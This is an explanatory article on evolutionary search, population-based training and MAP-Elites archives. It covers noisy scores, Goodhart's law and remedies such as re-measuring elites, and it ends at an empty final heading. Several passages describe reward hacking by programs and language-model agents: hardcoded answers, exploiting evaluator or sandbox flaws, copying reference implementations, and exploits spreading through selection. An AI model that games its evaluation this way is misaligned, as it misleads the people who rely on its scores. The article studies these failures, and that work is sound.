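# Evolutionary Search in AI Research Systems and Its Observed Safety Failures

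## Evolutionary search and the score it optimises

In evolutionary search, a computer program makes variants of earlier candidate solutions, scores each one automatically, chooses which to build on, and repeats. Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* traces the idea to the 1950s. Researchers developed three versions of it separately in the 1960s. In the United States, Fogel developed evolutionary programming and Holland developed the genetic algorithm, while in Germany, Rechenberg and Schwefel developed evolution strategies. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, followed in the early 1990s.

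AI researchers now apply the same procedure to neural networks, to programs and to AI agents. Two recent examples are AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The score guides the search in all of these systems, so a fault in the score can carry over into the results.

### The loop

The search starts by scoring one or more candidates. It then picks some as parents, makes new variants from them, scores the variants, and decides which candidates to keep. It repeats these steps until the time or budget runs out.

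Variation produces new candidates by mutating one parent or recombining two. The evaluator is the code or procedure that runs each variant and returns a number, which evolutionary computing calls fitness. Eiben and Schoenauer attribute 99% of the computation in most real-world problems to calculating fitness. Selection occurs when the search picks parents and again when it decides which candidates stay in the store. Through inheritance, a new variant keeps most of what its parent had, so gains can accumulate over many rounds, which they would not do if every candidate were a fresh guess.

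Selection is often partly random. Under roulette-wheel selection, a candidate's probability of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Under tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random and picks the one with the highest score. Weak candidates usually still have some chance of reproducing, and an example shows why that is useful.

Suppose a team wants a faster program to sort lists of numbers. The team's evaluator runs each program on a fixed set of test lists and returns the number of lists sorted per second, or zero if the program sorts any list incorrectly. After each generation, the search keeps the two highest-scoring programs, old or new.

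| Generation | New programs, with parent and score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A: 100 | A |
| 1 | B (from A): 140; C (from A): 0; D (from A): 95 | B and A |
| 2 | E (from B): 190; F (from B): 130; G (from A): 260 | G and E |
| 3 | H (from G): 310; I (from G): 0; J (from E): 185 | H and G |

Program A swaps neighbouring numbers until the list is in order. B adds a line that stops the program once a full pass makes no swaps. C and I contain bugs. G drops the swapping and inserts each number directly into its place, and H finds that place faster by repeatedly halving the range it searches. H is the winner, and its lineage (its chain of ancestors and changes) runs from A to G to H.

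B was the best program of the first generation, but it is not part of that lineage. If the team had kept only the top scorer, A would have disappeared after one round and G could not have descended from it. Eiben and Schoenauer call the general problem premature convergence. The population concentrates in a narrow region of the possible solutions, so the search loses the benefit of having many candidates but still has to score them all.

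### A written rule and separate candidates

Corne and Lones (2018), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, say that combining a population with selection between its members is what distinguishes these algorithms from most related search methods. This combination also makes the search explicit, because each candidate in the population is a separate object with a recorded score, and a written rule that anyone with access to the code can read determines which candidates become parents.

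The outer loop is the part of the system that applies the selection rule, runs the evaluations and keeps the archive of earlier variants. In *EvoViM* (2026), a system that evolves programs for visual agents, a language model writes each revision and a fixed gate determines whether it replaces its parent. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the framework scores and archives every program that an agent submits, but the agent can read any archived program and decides whether to use the high scorers it receives from neighbouring populations, so the model makes some of the choices about what to build on.

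Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts one network instead of choosing between rival candidates. The network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. At each step, the training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights a little that way: w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its slope and η the size of the step. Evolutionary search needs only a score, not a slope, so it also works on program text, where a tiny change in this sense does not exist. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows analytically that evolving a network's weights through very small random mutations is equivalent to a noisy form of gradient descent, but edits to code are rarely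 small in that way.

### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it continues the text piece by piece, and because its training text includes source code, it can also write and revise programs. The model only produces text, so to make it act, developers surround it with code that detects commands in the model's output, written in an agreed format, runs them, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. The model and this code together are called an agent, and the code is called the scaffold (or harness, in some papers).

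*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Updating the weights requires training, which takes a lot of computation and changes the model's behaviour broadly. Editing the scaffold is typically faster and easier to undo, but can still substantially change what the agent does. A search can therefore leave the language model frozen and evolve only the code around it.

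Language models also changed the variation step. Classical genetic programming altered programs at random, and a random change to working code usually breaks it. Lehman, Jain and colleagues argued in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) that models trained on code would do much better, because their training data includes records of programmers changing programs. Such a model can approximate the edits a person would be likely to make.

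*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the typical cycle. The outer loop prompts a model with the parent's source code, a problem description and instructions for improving the code. The model replies with a diff, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The evaluator runs the changed program, a database stores the program with its score, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) gives a formal version in which a prompted model carries out the evolutionary operators. Newer systems, including Ishibashi and colleagues' own, give the editing to a coding agent that can run its draft and fix errors before submitting it.

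*Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2023) compared edits written by a language model with standard edits on JCodec, a Java program. Up to 75% more of the model's patches passed the unit tests than patches from standard insertions. However, the model's patches were generally less diverse, which is a drawback for a method that depends on variety. The study tested only one program with a 2023 model, and a patch that passes the tests does not necessarily improve the program.

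### The score stands in for the goal

The team in the sorting example wants a program that sorts its users' lists quickly and correctly, but its evaluator returns only a speed, measured on one set of lists and one machine. Eiben and Schoenauer describe the fitness function as a heuristic estimate of quality and add that it is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem. If the evaluator does not measure memory use, memory use has no direct influence on which programs survive.

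Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, describes it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. In papers on evolutionary search, Ishibashi and colleagues call it "evaluation hacking", and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "objective hacking".

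The general principle behind it is Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

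The highest scores tend to overstate quality, partly because selection also favours measurement error. In a simple model, the score is M = G + ε, where G is true quality and ε is measurement error. A variant with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive ε. If G and ε are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a variant that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

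How much harm it does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are common enough, specifically if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher M goes with a lower G among the highest scores, and choosing the top scorer becomes actively harmful. An evaluator with a loophole looks more like this second case, because it measures nearly every program about right and a few absurdly wrong, and the search selects for those few.

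### Three ways to a misleading score

A successor to program H could score higher and still not be what the team wants, for quite different reasons.

A variant can score higher through a lucky measurement, because timings vary a little from run to run. Suppose the search produces 100 variants that all run at the same speed as H, 310 lists per second, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 100 readings will typically be around 335. The search keeps that variant as an improvement of 25 lists per second, although it is no faster than H, and a second timing would probably give about 310. Agents' scores are also noisy, because a language model's output has a random element. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for their own benchmark runs.

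Another variant might exploit a flaw in the evaluator. The test lists never change, so a program could store the correct answers in a table and look each one up. It would score 5,000 on every repeat, because the timing is accurate. A held-out test, which times the program on new lists that play no part in selection, would expose the trick. Ishibashi and colleagues name hardcoded outputs as a risk, along with programs that exploit boundary conditions of the scoring function. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds agents that copy a reference implementation or exploit edge cases of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which their code runs.

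The hardest case to notice is a real improvement with an unmeasured side effect. Imagine a variant that correctly sorts 400 lists per second, whatever the lists, but never releases the memory it uses. Repeated timings and tests on fresh lists both confirm the gain. The memory problem appears after the program has been running on a server for a day. Zhang and colleagues raise the same possibility for agents that edit themselves: if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

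Not all authors separate lucky scores, exploits and harmful side effects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* discusses harmful side effects under reward hacking, giving the example of agents that make social media posts more toxic to gain engagement. Separating the three is more useful in practice, because repeating a measurement catches a lucky score, a held-out test can catch an exploit, and neither will reveal a side effect that nobody measures.

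Some cases are still ambiguous. A sorting program that remembers lists it has already sorted is sensible if users often resubmit the same lists, but it is an exploit if only the evaluator repeats them. Someone has to specify the intended task, because the score can't be used to determine it. A count of reward hacks therefore means little on its own. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to report whether the system could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs they made, what rule they used to identify exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

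### Selection without intent

An exploit can take over a population without any variant intending it. Suppose a random edit to G introduces a bug that makes the program return the contents of a part of memory where the evaluator happens to have left the correct answers. The program now scores 5,000 lists per second without sorting any of them. It has no plan and no representation of the evaluator, but the outer loop keeps it because 5,000 is higher than 310.

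If this program is in a population with nineteen others that score 100 each, roulette-wheel selection will pick it as a parent with probability 5,000/6,900, or about 72% of the time, and most of its offspring will inherit the bug. Eiben and Schoenauer describe this as a general weakness of roulette-wheel selection, in which a single "super-individual" can take over the population in a very short time. Tournament selection slows the process. If each tournament draws three different programs out of the twenty, the buggy one enters only 15% of them, but it wins each time, and its share of the population grows as its offspring join. Ishibashi and colleagues also warn that one inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search effectively meaningless.

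Manheim and Garrabrant make this point more formally by dividing Goodhart's law into several forms. The adversarial form requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person doing the measuring. Two of the other forms need only selection pressure, and they cite evolutionary selection as an important example. In the regressional form, selecting for the score also selects for noise, as with the lucky timing. In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old link between score and goal no longer holds. Lists per second is a good guide to sorting speed among ordinary sorting programs, but a score of 5,000 no longer indicates sorting speed.

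Language models complicate this because they do not write variants at random. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on text versions of small grid-based safety tasks, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Before any training on those tasks, the models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden objective. A search that uses a language model to write its variants may therefore find exploits far more often than blind mutation would. A high score and a suspicious program are not enough to show that the model set out to cheat. That requires separate evidence, such as a record of what the model wrote while making the change.

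## Population-based training of neural networks

Population-based training combines evolutionary search with gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of several networks at once, while an outer evolutionary loop compares the networks, copies the better ones and changes their training settings.

Researchers call those settings hyperparameters. They include the learning rate, which is the step size η in gradient descent, and, for agents that learn from rewards, the strength of the incentive to try new actions. A person or another program has to choose the hyperparameters because gradient descent does not, and a poor choice can make training stall or fail.

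*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) proposed changing settings such as the learning rate while networks train in parallel. Two older approaches usually keep the settings fixed or on a simple schedule, although the best learning rate at the start of training is often not the best at the end. One trains many networks side by side under different settings and keeps the best network, so most of the computing goes into poor settings. The other uses the result of each training run to choose the settings for the next, which can take many full runs.

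### The algorithm

In population-based training, a variant is a network together with its hyperparameters and is usually called a member of the population. Each member trains by gradient descent and receives a score at intervals, such as its accuracy on a validation set (data kept apart from the training data). Once a member has trained long enough since its last change, the algorithm compares its score with those of the others. If the member is doing badly, the algorithm replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member, a step called exploit. The algorithm then changes the copied hyperparameters slightly, a step called explore, and the member resumes training.

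In simplified form, the pseudocode is:

```
for each member (weights θ, hyperparameters h), in parallel:
    until training ends:
        θ ← step(θ, h)              # one gradient update
        p ← eval(θ)                 # current score
        if ready(p, t, population): # trained long enough?
            θ′, h′ ← exploit(θ, h, p, population)
            if θ′ ≠ θ:              # it copied another member
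                θ ← θ′
                h ← explore(h′)
                p ← eval(θ)
        store (θ, h, p, t+1) in the population
return the θ with the highest p
```

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several versions of the exploit step. In one of these, truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. The explore step typically multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random. Each member can read the others' scores and saved weights from shared storage and apply these steps to itself, so no central coordinating program is needed.

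Suppose four networks start training with different learning rates. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm compares their scores, replaces the lowest-scoring network with a copy of the highest-scoring one, and then changes the copy's learning rate.

| Member | Steps 1–1,000 | Steps 1,001–2,000 | Steps 2,001–3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rate 0.1, score 22 | rate 0.024, score 70 | rate 0.024, score 71 |
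| 2 | rate 0.03, score 61 | rate 0.03, score 66 | rate 0.03, score 67 |
| 3 | rate 0.01, score 54 | rate 0.01, score 68 | rate 0.01, score 75 |
| 4 | rate 0.001, score 31 | rate 0.001, score 40 | rate 0.0192, score 73 |

At the first comparison, member 1 copies member 2 and multiplies the rate of 0.03 by 0.8, giving 0.024. At the second, member 4 copies member 1 and lowers the rate again, to 0.0192. Member 4's final weights have therefore trained at 0.03, then 0.024, then 0.0192. Two rounds of copying and changing produced this schedule, without anyone writing it.

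### The original results

Population-based training outperformed the baselines in the 2017 experiments, which used networks that are tiny by current standards. In the game experiments, the baseline was a random search with the same number of networks. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, population-based training raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181%. The gain was smaller for English-to-German translation, where the baseline was a heavily hand-tuned schedule. The score there rose from 22.30 to 22.65 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

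Copying weights and adapting hyperparameters worked best together. On one maze level, with 20 networks, the random-search baseline scored 82.2. Evolving only the hyperparameters gave 81.5, copying only the weights gave 74.2, and doing both gave 96.1. When Jaderberg and colleagues used a population's final hyperparameters as fixed settings in new runs, those runs did worse than the full method, so the changes during training mattered as well as the final values.

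### Agents with evolved rewards

A year later, the same DeepMind group let the population evolve part of the agents' rewards. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

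Winning is a poor training signal because it arrives once per game, after thousands of actions. Agents that received only this signal learned nothing. The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, so each agent had a table of 13 numbers, one for each type of point event, that converted events into rewards. Training then had two objectives:

- Inner: maximise E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)], where ρₜ is the game points at time t, w is the agent's own reward table and γ is a discount on later rewards.
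- Outer: maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

Reinforcement learning optimized the inner objective, and population-based training optimized the outer one. At intervals, the system paired an agent with another from the population and used their ratings to estimate the first agent's chance of winning. If the estimate fell below a set threshold, the first agent copied the second's network, hyperparameters and reward table. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

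The reward tables changed considerably over 450,000 games. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end of training, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

The finished agents won more often than strong human players. After twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won 25% of their games against a pair of agents on randomly generated maps. On one fixed map, however, the testers studied the agents' preferred routes and found a strategy that won consistently. Agents with hand-set rewards stopped improving before they reached the level of strong humans, but they had trained by self-play instead of in a population, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the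 evolved rewards.

Most uses of population-based training change how a member learns, but this one also changed the rewards it learned to pursue. The designers specified winning as the goal, but only the outer loop used it. Each agent learned from a table of rewards whose final values no person had written, and selection constrained those values only by favouring agents that won. The outer score here was close to the real goal, but with a flawed score, the same process could favour reward tables that train agents to exploit the flaw.

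*DexPBT* (2023) used population-based training for a similar purpose with simulated robot hands and arms, where designers would otherwise have to balance the reward coefficients by hand.

### Short-term gains and lost diversity

The comparison step uses only current scores. In the four-member example, member 3 started behind member 2 and overtook it later. If an early comparison had ranked member 3 last, the population would have lost it. Lowering the learning rate can cause the opposite problem. It often gives a quick gain as the weights settle but slows later progress, so a rule that copies the current leader will tend to lower the rate too soon.

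Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method is greedy in this sense and that this affects small populations most. On the Atari game Amidar, a population of 10 averaged 1,511 points, compared with 1,742 for random search, although results varied widely across the three repeats. A population of 80 averaged 3,018, compared with 2,055 for random search.

Copying also reduces diversity. The researchers drew the family trees of two populations, and in each, every final member descended from a single initial network. This version of the algorithm should reach that state if it runs long enough, because each copy comes from one member and a lineage that dies out never returns. The hyperparameters may still differ, but all the networks share the same early training. The capture-the-flag paper lists both greediness and the difficulty of maintaining diversity among its limitations.

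Later variants address these problems. *DexPBT* waits for 200 million training steps before it starts selection, to give members time to diverge, and it changes the hyperparameters of the middle 40% of agents but keeps their weights. PB2 replaces random changes with choices based on bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. According to *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), this gives performance guarantees and is particularly useful for small populations. FIRE PBT (Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training) takes into account how quickly members are improving. The 2025 paper focuses on how often selection happens, since short intervals favour quick gains and longer ones give slow starters time to catch up.

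*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of population-based training, analyses a softer option, a form of roulette-wheel selection in which a member's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(F), where F is its score. A member that scores one point below another is then about 37% as likely to be picked. The effect depends on the units of the score. If scores run from 0 to 100, a gap of ten points leaves the weaker member almost no chance.

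### Noisy and overfitted scores

Luck can affect population-based training in two ways. An agent may happen to find a good strategy during training, in which case its weights are better and copying them helps the rest of the population. An agent may also get a score that is too high by chance, as with the timings in the sorting example, and copying it may then overwrite a better agent.

One of the 2017 exploit rules partly addresses this. It compares two agents' last ten game scores and copies only if the difference passes a t-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. Averaging over more games also helps but makes selection slower to respond.

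Repeated selection on one validation set can also favour members that overfit to it. In the translation experiment, BLEU rose by 0.52 on the set used for selection and by 0.35 on a separate test set. Overfitting may explain some of the difference, though the two sets also contain different sentences. In the image-generation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected on one version of a quality score and reported another, to avoid overfitting to the reported version. Both versions improved.

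A hyperparameter schedule that works well in one training run may not work in another. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tuned hyperparameters while training simulated robots, then reused the best schedules in new runs. They found that the schedules did not transfer to other tasks, or even to new runs of the same task.

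### Population-based training for language models

Population-based training has rarely been used on language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the stage of training where a program checks each answer the model gives and rewards correct ones. The study compared a population of eight small models with eight models trained independently, using the same computing budget.

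Their selection rule is much more cautious than the original. On a set of logic puzzles called Enigmata, the validation set has only 229 puzzles, with two attempts at each, so at an accuracy of about 78%, chance alone would move the score by roughly two percentage points. The rule therefore changes only members in the bottom quarter, and the change depends on how far behind they are. If the best score is 78 and the scores have a standard deviation of 2, a member copies another only if it trails by more than 3.9 points. If it trails by between about 1.6 and 3.9 points, it keeps its weights and only its hyperparameters change. The rule also compares members after equal amounts of computing time, so that a slow learner does not rank higher merely because it has used more.

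| Enigmata test accuracy | Independent training | Copying only | Copying and mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good initial settings, average of eight | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Good initial settings, best on validation | 78.0% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Poor initial settings, average of eight | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |

With good initial settings, population-based training offers almost no benefit on this benchmark to a team that needs only one model, since the best independent model does about as well. The large benefit is protection against bad settings. Gains were bigger on NVIDIA's Nemotron tasks with a larger model, where average test accuracy rose from 55.0% to 63.8% and the model that was best on validation improved from 59.4% to 64.1%. Members of a population copy from one another, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how a second population would turn out.

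Mutation could also change some evaluation settings, including the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. A member could therefore score higher without a change to its weights. That is legitimate if users run the model at the same temperature. But the independent models kept their evaluation settings fixed, so part of the population's measured advantage over them could come from sampling instead of learning.

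Xu and colleagues also tried using a language-model agent instead of fixed rules to make the population decisions. They describe current systems of this kind as fragile and highly sensitive to prompting.

### Has the method produced reward hacking?

A brief search found no published case of reward hacking specific to population-based training. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the nearest example, a simulated two-legged robot called "Half Cheetah" that was supposed to run. After tuning, it learned to chain cartwheels together and moved so fast that the physics simulator broke down. The study used four tuning methods (population-based training, a variant of it, random search and Hyperband) and attributes the result to hyperparameter tuning in general.

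Xu and colleagues found exploitable flaws in their puzzle benchmark and repaired them. In two arithmetic games, the checker accepted operators that the rules forbid. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a model could earn about half the available score by always answering "no solution". They do not report that a population exploited either flaw.

The method could still spread an exploit. In the language-model study, the same checkers supplied both the training reward and the selection score. If a checker had a flaw, reinforcement learning could teach one member to exploit it, and selection would then copy that member's weights to others.

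## Quality-diversity search and its archives

A population that copies its leaders can end up descended from a single ancestor, as happened in population-based training. Quality-diversity search counters this by looking for many good solutions that differ from one another. It stores them in an archive and draws parents from there, so a weak but unusual variant can survive long enough to have strong descendants. *Quality Diversity* (2016) compares this with natural evolution, which spreads into many niches and optimises within each one.

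### Stepping stones and novelty search

A search that always builds on the highest scores gets stuck when the route to a good solution passes through worse ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them, and the wearer has to push them together first, which seems to make things worse. The paper calls a problem "deceptive" if following the score leads the search away from the goal, and uses "stepping stones" for the intermediate solutions that lead to the goal.

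Nobody usually knows in advance which variants are stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, therefore ignores the goal when it selects parents and favours variants that behave differently from earlier ones. It measures the novelty of a variant x as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k variants whose behaviour is most similar to that of x. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of variants that were highly novel when they first appeared.

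Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search by evolving small neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. The ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. Novelty search scored it by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the real route passed through places that the ordinary search scored much lower. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, the ordinary search in 3, and random selection of parents in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and the ordinary search both succeeded every time, but the ordinary search needed about three times as many evaluations.

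Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs after the researchers removed two walls, which let the robots leave the maze. The ordinary search succeeded in 2 of 100. A robot could count as novel by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty is also a score, and in the open maze it was no longer a good guide to progress.

Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the enclosed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places counted as the same. Rough descriptions of location did much less harm. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still found the goal.

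### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not favour good solutions over bad ones. MAP-Elites adds a preference for good ones within a grid of behaviours. Mouret and Clune (2015) presented the algorithm in a preliminary draft, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe it as the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm.

The user chooses a score and a few behaviour descriptors, which are measurable features that should vary across the archive. For a robot, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight. MAP-Elites divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which together form a grid of cells. Each cell holds one solution at most, its elite. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

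```
generate G random solutions and insert each by the rule below
repeat until the budget runs out:
    x  ← a randomly chosen elite
    x′ ← a randomly changed copy of x
    b  ← the cell that matches the behaviour of x′
    p  ← the score of x′
    if cell b is empty, or its elite scores less than p:
        store x′ and p in cell b, discarding any old elite
return the grid
```

Every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent. Scores matter only when a new solution competes with the current elite of its cell.

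The team with the sorting program could use two descriptors, code length (short or long) and whether the program needs extra memory, which give a grid of four cells. The table starts with programs A and B from the earlier example and adds four new ones. Its last column gives the QD-score, the sum of the scores of all elites in the grid.

| Program (parent) | Code | Extra memory | Score | What happens | QD-score |
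|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | no | 100 | fills an empty cell | 100 |
| B (A) | short | no | 140 | replaces A | 140 |
| K (B) | long | yes | 60 | fills an empty cell | 200 |
| L (B) | short | no | 120 | discarded, because B scores 140 | 200 |
| M (K) | long | yes | 330 | replaces K | 470 |
| N (M) | short | yes | 290 | fills an empty cell | 760 |

K splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, but it spends most of its time on needless copying. M removes the copying and is the fastest program of all. A search that kept only the two highest scorers would have dropped K at once, and M would never have existed. The archive kept K as a stepping stone to M because K had no competitor in its cell.

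The fourth cell, for long programs without extra memory, is still empty. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no such solution exists or because the search fails to find it.

The QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves the solution in a filled one, so it measures quality and diversity together. QD-scores are comparable only between runs that use the same grid and scoring function. The scoring function should not produce negative scores, because filling a cell could then lower the QD-score.

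Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. Their explanation is that the best route to a solution in one cell may start from a solution in another, as when N descended from M.

Later systems have borrowed from this design, including AlphaEvolve, whose program database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with an island model.

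### Why a lucky score stays in the archive

The replacement rule relies on accurate scores. If measurements are noisy, each cell tends to keep a solution whose score is too high by chance, and the size of this error is easy to calculate.

Suppose n programs in the same cell all have true quality q, and each program's single measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best reading is q + σz if one program's reading lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it. Averaging over all values of z gives the expected excess:

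E[best reading] − q = σ ∫ z · nφ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

Here φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from it falls below z. The excess is 1.54σ for n = 10 and 2.51σ for n = 100. In the earlier sorting example, σ was 10, so the best of 100 timings came out about 25 too high.

The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, reaching only 3.24σ for n = 1,000, but a long search makes many attempts. The excess also adds up across the grid. Ordinary measurement errors would largely cancel in a sum over a thousand cells, but these don't because selection favors upward errors in every cell. If each cell holds the highest-scoring of a hundred equally good programs, the QD-score is too high by about 25 points per cell.

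An elite with a recorded score of 335 and a true speed of 310 is also hard to remove. A newcomer that is just as fast has a 0.6% chance of getting a reading above 335. One with a true speed of 320 lists per second is better than the elite, but the algorithm will reject it 93% of the time. If it is accepted, the archive will overstate its speed by more than 15, because its reading must be above 335. MAP-Elites never remeasures an elite, so the recorded score can only go up. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) describe the same escalation in *Extract-QD Framework*, where only increasingly lucky solutions can displace existing ones.

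Noise in the descriptors causes a different mistake by putting solutions in the wrong cells. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added noise to both the scores and the descriptors in three tasks, two of which involved simulated robots. When they measured the final elites again, fewer than 20% belonged in the cells where MAP-Elites had put them.

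Overrated elites also appear in studies not designed to find them. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several algorithms on simulated robots. On a hopping task, MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD-score than one of the newer methods, but the researchers found that its solutions performed worse than the archive recorded, probably because each had entered the archive based on a single trial.

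In a 2023 study, Flageat and Cully compared MAP-Elites on a two-legged walking task with a baseline that filled the same kind of grid with random solutions. After they re-measured both archives, the random one had the higher QD-score. MAP-Elites had kept testing variations on similar solutions until some scored well by chance.

### Measuring the elites again

One remedy is to measure every candidate several times and use the average. Averaging four measurements halves the standard deviation of the error, and therefore the expected excess, but the same budget then covers only a quarter as many candidates. Averaging worked less well than Flageat and Cully expected, and on two of their four tasks it did no better than plain MAP-Elites. They suggest that early solutions are often unreliable (a robot may walk on one attempt and fall on the next), and that averaging removes them before they can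 lead to better solutions.

Adaptive sampling, which Justesen, Risi and Mouret proposed in 2019, concentrates extra measurements on elites and the candidates that might replace them. A newcomer can replace an elite only if it is still ahead after the same number of measurements, and an elite is measured again whenever it beats a challenger. In the 2020 tests by Flageat and Cully, one version did worse than plain MAP-Elites because it never moved an elite out of the wrong cell, so a good solution in the wrong cell blocked that cell for the rest of the run. A second version, which could move elites, did about as well as measuring every candidate 50 times and reached that level sooner.

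Flageat and Cully's own method, Deep-Grid, measures each solution only once. Each cell holds up to 50 solutions, and once a cell is full, each new solution replaces a random existing one, even if the existing one scored higher. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks a cell at random and then uses roulette-wheel selection within it. Good solutions that reliably land in a cell fill it with similar offspring, while those that got there by luck gradually disappear. Deep-Grid misjudged only about 20% of the cells. However, it has trouble converging on the best solution because it can discard that one too.

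Archive-sampling, introduced in 2023, re-evaluates the whole archive every generation and averages the results. Deep-Grid did best on three of the four tasks. On Ant, a simulated walking robot and the hardest task, archive-sampling and a closely related method beat all the others when the budget was large enough.

Re-measuring the whole archive every generation is often impractical, since it may hold more solutions than the search can measure in that time. Extract-ME, the 2025 method from Flageat and colleagues, uses a fixed 25% of its measurements on existing elites. It takes them out of the grid, measures them again, and places each in the cell indicated by its combined results. Each cell also keeps up to eight candidates, so another can replace the elite if it moves to a different cell or no longer ranks first.

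With 1,024 measurements per generation, Extract-ME matched the best earlier method on every task and beat all earlier methods on Ant. The same group then added re-testing to PGA-MAP-Elites, an algorithm that also uses reinforcement learning. In each generation, the new version used 32 of its 128 measurements to re-test existing elites and the other 96 to test new solutions. It beat the original on all three tasks with the same total budget, so the benefit of re-testing outweighed the loss of the candidates it displaced. All of these tests used simulated robots, where a measurement takes little compute, whereas re-testing a language-model agent on a long benchmark takes far more.

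Re-testing does not catch a program that exploits the evaluator, because its score is the same every time. MAP-Elites is no more likely to choose such a program as a parent than any other elite, whereas roulette-wheel selection would strongly favour it. Its offspring can still inherit the exploit, land in other cells and replace legitimate programs there. In an island model, copying high scorers between populations can spread the exploit further.

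### Language models as editors and judges

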